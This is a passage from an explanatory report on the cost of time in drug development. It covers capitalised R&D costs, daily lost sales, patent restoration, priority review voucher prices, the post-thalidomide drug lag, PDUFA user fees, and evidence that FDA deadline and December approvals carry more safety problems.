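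DiMasi works at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which receives some of its funding from drug companies, but he and his co-authors reported no outside funding for this study.

Other critics questioned the interest. MedCity News (2015) reported that Jerry Avorn, a Harvard physician, objected that the cost of capital made up nearly half of the headline figure. At 3% a year, a rate that economists often use for public projects, the total falls to $1,653 million, and interest accounts for 16% of it. At 15%, the total is $3,344 million and interest accounts for 58%. Investors value $1 billion today more than $1 billion in ten years, so disputing the rate is more reasonable than leaving out interest altogether.

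Estimates from public data are lower. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) used research spending from the financial filings of 268 companies to estimate the cost of each month that one patient spends in a trial. They applied this to 38 drugs approved in 2019. The mean development cost per drug was $1.31 billion and the median $708 million, including failures and interest at 8.1%. Leaving out two drugs lowered the mean to $950 million, so a few expensive projects explain much of the gap between mean and median.

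Before the allowance for failures, interest raised the mean cost from $369 million to $525 million, so time accounts for 30% of the cost. This share is lower than DiMasi's 45% partly because Mulcahy and colleagues used a lower interest rate. They also spread all research spending over the months when patients were in trials, which counts too little interest on money spent in the laboratory years earlier.

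Another study of public data, reported by BioWorld (2020), found a median capitalised cost of $985 million for 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018. Studies based on public filings have their own bias. The Petrie-Flom Center (2017) noted that one covered only ten cancer drugs, all from small companies registering their first product.

### Lost sales per day

For decades, people in the industry said that each day of delay cost a company $4 million in sales. Getz (2024), in *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?*, traced this figure to estimates from 1993, made by dividing the yearly sales of a typical blockbuster by 365. Researchers at the Tufts Center, which Getz directs, replaced it using data on 645 drugs launched since 2000. They divided each drug's total sales by the number of days since its launch and got about $500,000 a day in 2023 dollars, or $15 million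 a month.

The team also divided the budgets of 409 trials by their lengths. Trials in phases 2 and 3 cost an average of about $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million a month. Phase 3 trials alone average $55,716 a day, and phase 1 trials $7,829. An extra day may cost less than these averages. For example, a company waiting for the last patient in a trial has already paid for most of the work.

The centre has published two estimates of the sales lost per day of delay. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) also used 645 drugs but put the loss at $800,000 a day. The difference may come from how very successful drugs were handled. According to Healthcare Economist's *Time is money* (2024), the journal version of the study excluded drugs with sales more than two standard deviations from the mean, a step the later paper does not mention.

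Daily sales vary widely across drugs. About 37.7% sold more than $1 million a day, and 3.1% sold more than $7 million. These drugs alone would bring the mean for all drugs to at least $560,000, so $500,000 is better read as the loss on a fairly ordinary drug. Getz also reports that average daily sales fall by $80,000 to $100,000 with each successive launch year. Some of that decline may come from the method, since recent drugs have had less time to build up sales.

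Lost sales exceed lost profit, and a late drug may still make most of those sales later. Share prices provide a rough check. Farmer and Khmelnitskaya (2026) inferred the value of drugs from how investors reacted to news about their development. For companies outside the largest 5%, the average drug was worth $2.16 billion. If that is its value at launch, a month's delay costs about $18 million at a discount rate of 10.5% a year. This is close to the $15 million in sales, although the two calculations measure different things.

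Both figures assume that the drug reaches the market. With DiMasi's success rates, a day's delay at the start of phase 1 costs only an expected $59,000 in sales, because most drugs at that stage will fail. A day's delay during FDA review costs about $450,000. Delay therefore becomes much more expensive as a product gets closer to release and the company becomes more confident that it can sell it.

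### The patent clock

A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application. Companies usually apply before human trials begin, so testing uses up years in which they could have sold the drug without competition from cheap copies. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives some of this time back and makes copies easier to approve once protection ends.

The patent extension equals half the testing time plus all of the review time. Testing time runs from the date human trials may begin to the date the company applies for approval, and review time runs from then until approval. Only time after the grant of the patent counts, and the government deducts any time when the company did not pursue approval diligently. The extension cannot exceed five years, and it cannot leave the patent with more than 14 years to run after approval. A company can extend only one patent for each drug.

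Suppose a company applies for a patent three years before trials and receives it by the time trials begin. Testing takes seven years and review takes one, so the drug reaches the market with nine years of patent left. The extension is 7/2 + 1, or 4.5 years, which gives the company 13.5 years of protected sales. The table shows what happens if testing is shorter or longer.

| Years of testing | Patent left at approval | Extension | Years of protected sales |
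|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 7 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

A sixth year of testing does not shorten protection, because the 14-year cap had already cut the extension at five years. An eighth year shortens it by six months, and a ninth by a full year because the extension has reached its maximum. When neither cap applies, the Act restores all the time spent in review but only half the time spent in testing, which gives companies a reason to favour drugs they can test quickly.

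Even so, early sales matter more to an investor than late ones. Discounted at 10.5% a year, a dollar that arrives 13 years after launch is worth 27 cents at launch. If sales are the same every year, postponing them all by a year costs the company more than five times as much as losing the last six months of protection. Patent restoration therefore removes only a small part of the cost of delay.

The FDA also gives a drug with a new active ingredient at least five years of protection that doesn't depend on its patents. That period starts at approval, so slow testing cannot shorten it.

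### First place and better drugs

A delayed company can also lose its place in the market. Studies of real drug classes (groups of drugs that work in the same way) suggest a smaller gap between first and second place than in the race between A and B, which had $10 billion for first and $4 billion for second.

*Order of Market Entry* (1995), a review of the evidence by Gurumurthy Kalyanaram, William Robinson and Glen Urban, proposes a rough rule for anti-ulcer drugs and packaged consumer goods, under which the *n*th product to enter the market sells 1/√*n* times as much as the first. The second product sells 71% as much as the first, and the third 58%. With two drugs on the market, the first would get 59% of sales. If A and B split their $14 billion this way, the gap between the prizes would be $2.4 billion, and a lone month of delay in an even race would cost $0.3 billion instead of $0.8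 billion.

*Pharma's First-to-Market Advantage* (2014), a larger study by Myoung Cha and Flora Yu of the consulting firm McKinsey, found an even smaller advantage. It covered 492 drugs in 131 classes. Ten years after launch, the first drug in a class had, on average, a market share about six percentage points higher than if the drugs in that class had split the market equally. Neither result isolates the effect of timing, because a company with more money and experience may both finish sooner and sell better, which would make early arrival look more valuable than it is.

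A later drug can overtake the first if doctors think it is better. Tagamet, the first ulcer drug of its class, reached the US market in 1977. Zantac followed in 1983. It had fewer interactions with other medicines and a more convenient dose, and by the end of the decade it was outselling Tagamet despite a higher price. Lipitor was the fifth statin (a type of cholesterol drug) on the US market. It arrived about ten years after the first and became the best-selling drug in the world. It lowered cholesterol more than the older statins did at their usual doses.

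In a 1977 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Ronald Bond and David Lean found a similar pattern in two drug markets. Heavy promotion or a low price did little to displace the first brand, but a later drug with a medical advantage could succeed if its maker promoted it well. A company that spends an extra year improving its drug may therefore recover the sales it loses by arriving second.

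A delay is more likely to change the order in which competing drugs reach the market when the first drug's lead is short. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette reported in 2004 that the first drug in a class had the market to itself for a median of 10.2 years in the 1970s, but only 1.2 years in the late 1990s. A three-month delay would rarely have changed which company came first in the 1970s, but it could have done so in some cases by the late 1990s.

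### A market price for four months

Companies also buy time directly. When the FDA approves a drug for a rare childhood disease, certain tropical diseases or some public health emergencies, it may give the maker a priority review voucher. The maker can sell the voucher or use it to get a faster review of another drug. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register, owners can resell a voucher until somebody uses it.

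For a drug with a new active ingredient, a voucher replaces the standard review target with the priority target, which is four months shorter. The voucher doesn't guarantee the buyer approval or change the required trials or the standard of evidence.

The first disclosed sale of a priority review voucher, in 2014, was for $67.5 million, and the record price, $350 million, was set in 2015. Prices then fell. In 2018 Jazz Pharmaceuticals bought a voucher from Spark Therapeutics for $110 million, which Citeline's *Priority Review Voucher Crash* described as the lowest price since 2014. In 2025 Jazz sold a voucher of its own for $200 million, the highest price in almost a decade according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for 200m*.

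Prices stayed near that level in 2026. Fierce Pharma's *priority review voucher* page lists sales at $205 million in February and $180 million in April. RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* reports another sale at $195 million. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to a $190 million sale of a voucher it received in September. In October, Ultragenyx agreed to sell one for $203 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash* (2026).

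These five prices average $195 million, or about $49 million for each of the four months. Actual reviews may shrink by less than the target. Brown and colleagues found a 103-day difference between priority and standard reviews, which raises the price to about $58 million a month.

Both figures are more than three times the $15 million in monthly sales from the Tufts study, mainly because voucher buyers are not typical. If a company gained only earlier income, at a discount rate of 10.5%, its drug would have to be worth about $6 billion at launch to justify paying $195 million for a voucher. Launching four months earlier would be worth about $71 million for the average drug in Farmer and Khmelnitskaya's study, so its owner would do better to sell a voucher than to use one. Companies whose drugs already qualify for priority review don't need to buy one.

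Vouchers are also scarce. *Priority Review Voucher Watch*, an online tracker, counted 106 issued and 61 used by December 2025, while the FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year. With so few for sale, the price settles near what the least eager successful buyer will pay. Most companies would pay less, and a few with the most valuable drugs might pay much more.

Changes in supply can therefore move the price even when the value of time stays the same. The FDA's authority to award new childhood-disease vouchers lapsed in December 2024. Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising* reported rising prices in 2025 and cited lawyers who expected the lapse to make the remaining kinds of voucher more valuable. Congress restored the programme on 3 February 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Congress reauthorizes pediatric priority review voucher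 program in FY2026 budget* explains. (The FDA commissioner's separate National Priority Voucher, which Barrie (2026), in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*, reported on in November, is not transferable and so has no market price.)

Buyers may also be paying partly to overtake a rival. Regeneron and Sanofi bought the $67.5 million voucher and used it for Praluent, a cholesterol drug. Amgen had applied first for approval of a competing drug, Repatha, but because of the voucher, the FDA approved Praluent first, in July 2015, and Repatha in August. Repatha later outsold Praluent anyway, though Amgen had also challenged its rival in a long patent dispute. If the FDA had shortened both reviews by four months, patients could have had both drugs sooner, but Regeneron and Sanofi would not have overtaken Amgen.

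## The drug lag and user fees

Delays in drug approval harm patients who need a useful drug, but they can also protect patients by keeping a harmful drug off the market. The United States made drug approval much slower after 1962 and began to speed up the FDA's review in 1992. Researchers have used both changes to estimate the harm from delay and what it takes to shorten it.

### The law after thalidomide

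In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 children. The United States mostly avoided this harm because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to clear the drug without better evidence of its safety. The scandal still led Congress to pass stricter drug rules, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, in 1962.

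Under the previous 1938 law, a company had to satisfy the FDA that its drug was safe. If the agency did not reject the drug within 60 days, the company could start selling it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes four changes under the new law. Companies had to submit scientific evidence that a drug worked. They also had to send the FDA animal results and a trial plan before testing a drug in people. The law gave the FDA power over advertising claims and ended automatic approval after 60 days.

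Thalidomide was a safety failure, and the old law already covered safety. The amendments required proof of effectiveness, which addressed a different problem and took many more tests. They therefore added both overhead and serial delay, and they removed the time limit on the FDA's review. The average time from application to approval rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to data that Grabowski and his co-authors call crude.

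This common delay gave no firm a head start over its rivals, but it made American patients wait.

### Drugs that Britain had first

The *drug lag* is the delay between a drug reaching patients in one country and reaching them in another. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Britain had similar medical standards but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first. The lag was most marked for heart, stomach, lung, diuretic and antibacterial drugs.

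The gap lasted into the 1980s. *Rx*, a Cato Institute article by University of Rochester researchers, found similar ratios up to March 1979. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States, a much smaller imbalance than Wardell's. But the average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade it studied, ranging from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

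These counts do not measure how much patients lost, because a minor variant of an old drug counts as much as a breakthrough. According to Econlib's entry on the drug lag, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because a relatively safe type of sleeping pill, sold in Britain as nitrazepam, reached them five years late. Britain's earlier access also led to more side effects from new drugs, but Wardell considered these a tiny part of all the harm from medicines and thought Britain had gained on balance.

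### Why new drugs became rarer

Some drugs were never introduced at all. American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how introductions had responded to demand before the amendments and used that relationship to predict introductions afterward. Demand did not explain the fall, so he attributed all of it to the amendments. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile, reports that he put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

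Peltzman's method cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed out that drug introductions had also fallen in Britain, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide itself had made doctors and companies wary of new drugs, and that the number introduced would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Better methods of detecting harm might also have led companies to test more without any new law.

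A further objection is that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Using ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, Peltzman found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. Those ratings may have been generous. When the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed some 3,400 products approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, they eventually judged about 30% ineffective. Their review included combinations of older ingredients, so the figure is not directly comparable with Peltzman's, but it suggests that the law did more good than he concluded.

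Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the law from the effects of scarcer discoveries, fear after thalidomide and better toxicology, which should have affected both countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its former level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Their fuller analysis implies that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

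On a proportional scale, a doubling accounts for about two-fifths of a sixfold change. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation, but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it. The British comparison could understate the law's effect, because British companies developed drugs for the American market and Britain tightened its own safety checks in 1963. The comparison uses only two years of British data from before the amendments, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

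### Fees in return for deadlines

By the 1980s the FDA's review typically took more than two years. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) describes one reason officials had little incentive to hurry. Congress could punish them for approving a harmful drug, while patients who suffered because a good drug was late were much harder to see.

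Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, drugmakers paid user fees, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and committed to target times for reviewing applications. In the first year, a company paid $100,000 for an application with clinical data, plus annual fees for its factories and products. By 2004 the application fee was $573,500. Small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases could get waivers or exemptions. In 2002, fees paid for 47% of the $347.6 million the FDA spent on processing drug applications.

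Under the first agreement, the FDA aimed to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. It later cut the standard target to ten months. GAO notes that applications for new active ingredients now get two extra months, and that a major amendment during the review can add another three.

The FDA can meet its target by sending the company a list of deficiencies, so the review clock is weaker than the 60-day rule of 1938, which let a company sell its drug if the agency stayed silent. Some researchers suspect that the clock's deadlines cause hasty approvals.

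Under PDUFA, drug companies paid for extra reviewers and waited less for a decision, so an added expense replaced part of the delay before they could sell a drug. The arrangement covered only the review, and Berndt and his co-authors found that it had no appreciable effect on the time companies spent testing drugs in people.

### How much the bargain achieved

*US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*, by Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers, covers 1,475 new drugs approved from 1980 to 2024. The median review time was 26.6 months before PDUFA and 10.0 months from 2012 on. Some of that fall reflects a change in the kinds of drugs under review. Cancer drugs, for example, have become much more common and usually qualify for one of the FDA's programmes for selected drugs.

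Reviews were already getting faster before 1992. Berndt and his co-authors analysed 662 approvals, adjusting for priority status, type of disease and several other factors. They estimated that approval times had been falling by 1.7% a year, and that PDUFA added 7.6% a year to that decline in its first five years and 3.6% a year in the next five. The table compares the average times with their estimates of what the times would have been without the law.

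| Year | With PDUFA | Without PDUFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 24.2 months | 24.2 months |
| 1997 | 14.9 months | 22.3 months |
| 2002 | 14.2 months | 20.4 months |

By 2002, PDUFA accounted for about six of the ten months saved (62%). Most of the gain came in the first five years, perhaps because the FDA made the easiest improvements first.

The 62% estimate depends heavily on the earlier trend, which is hard to measure. Given the study's margin of error, approval times might have fallen by anywhere from 0.1% to 3.3% a year without PDUFA. If the 2002 average stays at 14.2 months, PDUFA would account for nearly all of the improvement at the low end of that range and about a third at the high end. The evidence that PDUFA shortened approval times is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it shortened them.

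Even so, companies paid little for the time they gained. The FDA collected $149.1 million in fees in 2002. If the makers of the roughly 34 new drugs approved in a typical year had paid all of it, each drug would have cost them $4.4 million, or about $7.4 million in 2023 prices. At the Tufts Center's estimate of $500,000 in sales a day, that equals about two weeks' sales, in return for a gain of six months. Rivals pay on the same terms, so the fees do not change which company reaches the market first.

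### Why half of applications failed the first time

Patients cannot use a drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency responds to the application promptly. The FDA approved only 14% of standard drugs within 12 months of application in PDUFA's first five years, and 20% in the next five. Much of the remaining delay came from applications that needed another round of review.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 applications for new active ingredients submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 in the first round and another 71 later. For those 71, the median wait after the first refusal was 435 days, more than twice the six months that PDUFA had saved. For a drug with sales of $500,000 a day, a wait that long would postpone about $218 million in sales.

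Their figures also show which problems companies managed to fix:

| Reason for first refusal | Applications | Approved later |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |

Some of the FDA's refusals protected patients. In 11 cases, more patients died on the new drug than on the treatment it was tested against, and the agency approved none of those drugs during the study. Another 20 drugs worked better than a placebo but not well enough compared with existing treatments.

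Other refusals came from poor planning. In 24 applications, the company had not established the best dose. In 20, the trials measured something that did not show a meaningful benefit, such as a laboratory reading with no known link to patients' health. In 11, the trials enrolled the wrong kinds of patients. If no application had more than one of these faults, they affected 55 of the 151 refusals, or 36%. Adding the 23 with only manufacturing or labelling problems brings the total to 52%, so about half is a reasonable upper limit on how many refusals better preparation could have prevented. The classification relied on the judgement of FDA staff, who were assessing their own agency's decisions.

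Preventing a refusal can take time too. Doubts about dose affected 8% of all applications. If each of those refusals delayed approval by 435 days, they added an average of 35 days per application. Requiring every company to run an extra dose study would therefore save time only if the study delayed applications by less than five weeks, leaving aside drugs that companies abandon after a refusal. Testing several doses within phase 3 could avoid that delay but would require a larger trial. Sacks and his co-authors also recommend that companies discuss doses, patients and measures of success with the FDA while they can still change the trial.

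### Who waits now

The United States now usually gets new drugs first. Lythgoe and colleagues studied 89 cancer drugs that both American and European regulators approved between 2010 and 2019 (reported in Clinical Trials Arena). The FDA approved 95% of them first, and European approval followed a median of 241 days later.

Almost all of this lag came from slower review in Europe. Companies applied there a median of 20 days after applying in the United States. The median time from application to approval was 200 days in the United States and 426 in Europe. About 62 of the European days passed between the scientific committee's opinion and the European Commission's formal decision, so part of the delay added no scientific checking. But American doctors had less published evidence when the drugs arrived. The FDA approved about one in three drugs before a journal had published the main trial,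 while European regulators did so for fewer than one in ten.

Late applications matter more outside Europe. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays Among The FDA* tracked 241 drugs of all kinds that American or European regulators approved from 2014 to 2018. Median review times in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan ranged only from 9.2 to 14.1 months. But on average, companies applied about six months later in Canada than in the United States, about ten months later in Japan, and about 16 months later in Australia. The Australian figure is the least certain because nearly half of the application dates there were missing.

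Japan had the shortest median review of the five, but Japanese patients often waited longer than Americans because companies applied late or not at all. Companies tended to apply sooner where the market was larger, and drugs with more medical value reached regulators about six months earlier than those with little. Faster review would not keep companies from putting off their applications.

Regulation can also cause companies to apply late. Grabowski and his co-authors noted that the FDA had historically been unwilling to accept foreign trials as proof, so a company with a drug already on sale in Britain might have to repeat its tests before applying in the United States. Wardell's comparison measured the whole lag and could not separate the time spent repeating tests from the time the FDA spent on its review.

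### Lives gained and lost

In 2008 Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk and Eric Sun examined whether faster approvals under PDUFA had been worth any loss of safety. They valued the extra months of access at $7–11 billion for drugmakers and $7–20 billion for patients, or $14–31 billion in all. The estimate for patients depends on how much of a drug's value its maker captures by charging a high price under patent. At $100,000 per year of life, the total equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

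To estimate the harm, they counted injuries and deaths from drugs submitted under PDUFA and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They attributed all of this harm to PDUFA, even though the FDA might have approved the same drugs without it. They called the result, about 56,000 life-years lost, an extreme upper bound.

The life-years gained were converted from dollars, so they depend on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, put the maximum cost of reduced safety at $5.6–16.6 billion, which corresponds to roughly $100,000–300,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the benefits published in 2008 equal 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower end of that range no longer exceeds the harm.

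The count of deaths is a bigger weakness. It came from reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Merck sold the arthritis drug Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when evidence showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The estimate based on the reports was 1,349 Vioxx deaths. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of patients on Vioxx with those of patients on similar drugs. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States. If 44% were fatal, at least 38,700 people died. At 16 years of life lost per death, the figure Philipson and his co-authors used, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years, over ten times their upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together.

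An FDA official objected that Graham's total came from a model with many assumptions. Even if the total is right, it does not show that PDUFA did more harm than good. If the FDA would have approved Vioxx anyway six months later, and the danger would have taken just as long to emerge, then PDUFA only made the deaths happen earlier. But if a slower review would have led the FDA to refuse the drug or restrict its use, many of those deaths would be attributable to PDUFA, and they could outweigh everything that patients and companies gained from faster approval.

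## Decisions made against a deadline

Nobody can repeat the Vioxx review at a slower pace to see whether it would have ended differently. Researchers have instead compared drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, explain the effect of a deadline with the example of a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes marking a term paper. The rule changes nothing for professors who used to take 15 minutes, but many who used to take an hour will now finish at around 30 minutes, and their marks may become less reliable.

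The FDA risked losing its user fees if it finished fewer than 90% of its reviews on time. An application that had missed its deadline could no longer count towards the 90%, so reviewers had less reason to hurry with it. If reviewers rush to meet deadlines, approvals should increase just before the deadline and drop off after it. Drugs approved just before the deadline should also have more safety problems later.

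### The 2008 study and the FDA's objections

In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, tested this on 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a drug label. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 of the 97 drugs approved within two months of their deadlines (14%) had such a problem, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%).

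The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. Its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, said the deadlines were guidelines and the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. But earlier that year, another senior official had told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary, which suggests that some had not felt free to.

One dispute was about how many drugs belonged in the near-deadline group. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline, compared with 31% in Carpenter's data. The difference may be partly because Carpenter counted months from a company's first application, while the FDA sets a new deadline for each later round of review. The FDA would count a drug approved on the last day of its second round as on deadline, while Carpenter would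 count it as long past.

Carpenter then published a correction. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said that the FDA's records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the new figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 near-deadline drugs, hardly changed from the original count, and about 11 others, up from seven. The near-deadline rate was now about three times the other rate, down from more than four times.

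A gap this wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If deadlines caused the whole gap, they led to severe problems with about nine drugs in 13 years. Carpenter himself said that nobody could point to a single drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

### When the deadline moved, so did the approvals

A larger study in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, analysed the review times of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. The table shows this chance under the deadlines divided by the chance in the same month of review before the 1992 law.

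| Type of drug and deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | One month after | Two months after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Standard, 12 months (from 1992) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard, 10 months (from 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

For priority drugs, the law raised the chance of approval about eight times as much in the sixth month as in the fourth. Carpenter and his co-authors wrongly describe this as an eightfold rise in the chance of approval between the fourth month and the sixth. Their "before" and "after" figures for each month are reciprocals of each other, so each compares the same month under two sets of rules.

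The evidence on timing is still strong. When the standard deadline moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in approvals moved with it, which a change in the drugs would not easily explain. Approvals rose again three months after each deadline. Some of the drugs in this second rise probably met a deadline that a major amendment had extended, but the study counted them as approved away from a deadline. If deadlines do harm, this misclassification would make the measured difference too small.

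The safety comparison covered 337 drugs submitted from 1993 on and adjusted for the disease each drug treats, how many earlier drugs treat it, priority status, the company's experience and the year of application. Approval in the two months before the deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. At those ratios, if 5% of other drugs received a new warning, about 15% of near-deadline drugs would, and if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 12% of near-deadline drugs would be.

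Both estimates are imprecise because these events are rare. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and from 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Companies also discontinued particular doses or forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Difficult drugs may take longer anyway

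Reviewers can approve a drug quickly when the trial results are clear. When the results are doubtful, they ask more questions and may use all the time they have. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore have more problems later even if nobody rushed.

Carpenter and his colleagues tried to rule this out by matching drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Matching can account for traits that researchers can observe, such as the disease or priority status, but not for a reviewer's private doubts about a trial, which may be the main reason for a long review.

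They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved in the same months of review before 1992, when those months had no special importance. The near-deadline drugs again did worse. However, the median review before the law took more than two years, so a drug approved in its twelfth month was one of the quickest and perhaps one of the simplest. After the law, a twelfth-month approval was ordinary, so the two groups may differ in difficulty even though their reviews took equally long.

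A more convincing test compares drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it. Carpenter and colleagues did this in 2007 and reported that the two groups had substantially different records after approval. If difficult drugs simply take longer, those that missed the deadline should be at least as risky as those that met it, so difficulty alone does not easily explain a worse record among drugs approved just before it.

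The broader comparison with all other drugs has another problem, because many of those drugs went through a second round of review. Sacks and colleagues found that this often took more than a year, enough time for a company to run another trial or correct the dose. A second round gives reviewers new evidence as well as more time, and this may explain some of the gap between 15% and 5%.

FDA staff have argued that more time with the same evidence would not help. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues looked for predictors of later safety problems in the information available before approval. Drugs that had priority review or already carried a boxed warning were more likely to have serious safety events later, but other easily quantified facts generally did not predict them. One of the researchers, Clark Nardinelli, wrote the FDA's 2008 reply to Carpenter.

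The FDA also has to settle the wording of a drug's label, including the warnings and which patients should not take the drug, and it usually does this in the last weeks of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said that deadlines left too little time for this work and for consulting outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its expert committees less often about drugs subject to deadlines. It also seemed to consult them less about drugs approved near their deadlines than about other drugs, but this difference was significant in only one of two analyses. A later black-box warning may therefore mean that the FDA was right to approve the drug but rushed the label.

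### The December rush

Reviewers also seem to hurry before dates that have no official importance. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals, compared with about 8% if they had been spread evenly. The FDA approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

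Approvals rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. The researchers think that officials like to finish pending work before a holiday. An annual quota would not explain the American pattern, because the FDA's financial year ends in September.

These dates help with the problem of difficult drugs, because a doubtful application may take longer but is no more likely to finish in December. Cohen and his co-authors checked whether companies timed their applications to benefit from a lenient December review. American drugs with December target dates had no more reports of harm than others, and drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest.

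Those drugs nevertheless had about 20% more reported side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate was clearly statistically significant, while the American one narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. Drugs approved at the end of the month showed a similar pattern, which was clearer in the American data. December drugs did even worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month.

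Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them, but adjusting for US market size did not remove the difference. The 20% difference is much smaller than Carpenter's odds ratios, but the two aren't directly comparable because most reported side effects never lead to a withdrawal or a new warning.

Cohen and colleagues estimated how many deaths the extra reports represented. The United States and the European Union together approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months averaged 1,200 reports each. An extra 20% for the December drugs comes to about 18,500 reports a year. At the American rate, 7.6% of these would involve a death, or roughly 1,400 deaths. Under other assumptions, the total rose to as many as 9,000. These figures indicate only the rough scale, since many deaths go unreported and a report does not prove that the drug was the cause.

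If regulators are usually too cautious, hasty approvals could still do more good than harm, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just before Christmas. The researchers suggest limiting how many drugs an agency approves in one month, or giving December approvals a final check in January. At the Tufts Center's estimate of $500,000 in sales a day, a four-week wait would postpone about $14 million in sales per drug.

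### Two studies of review speed

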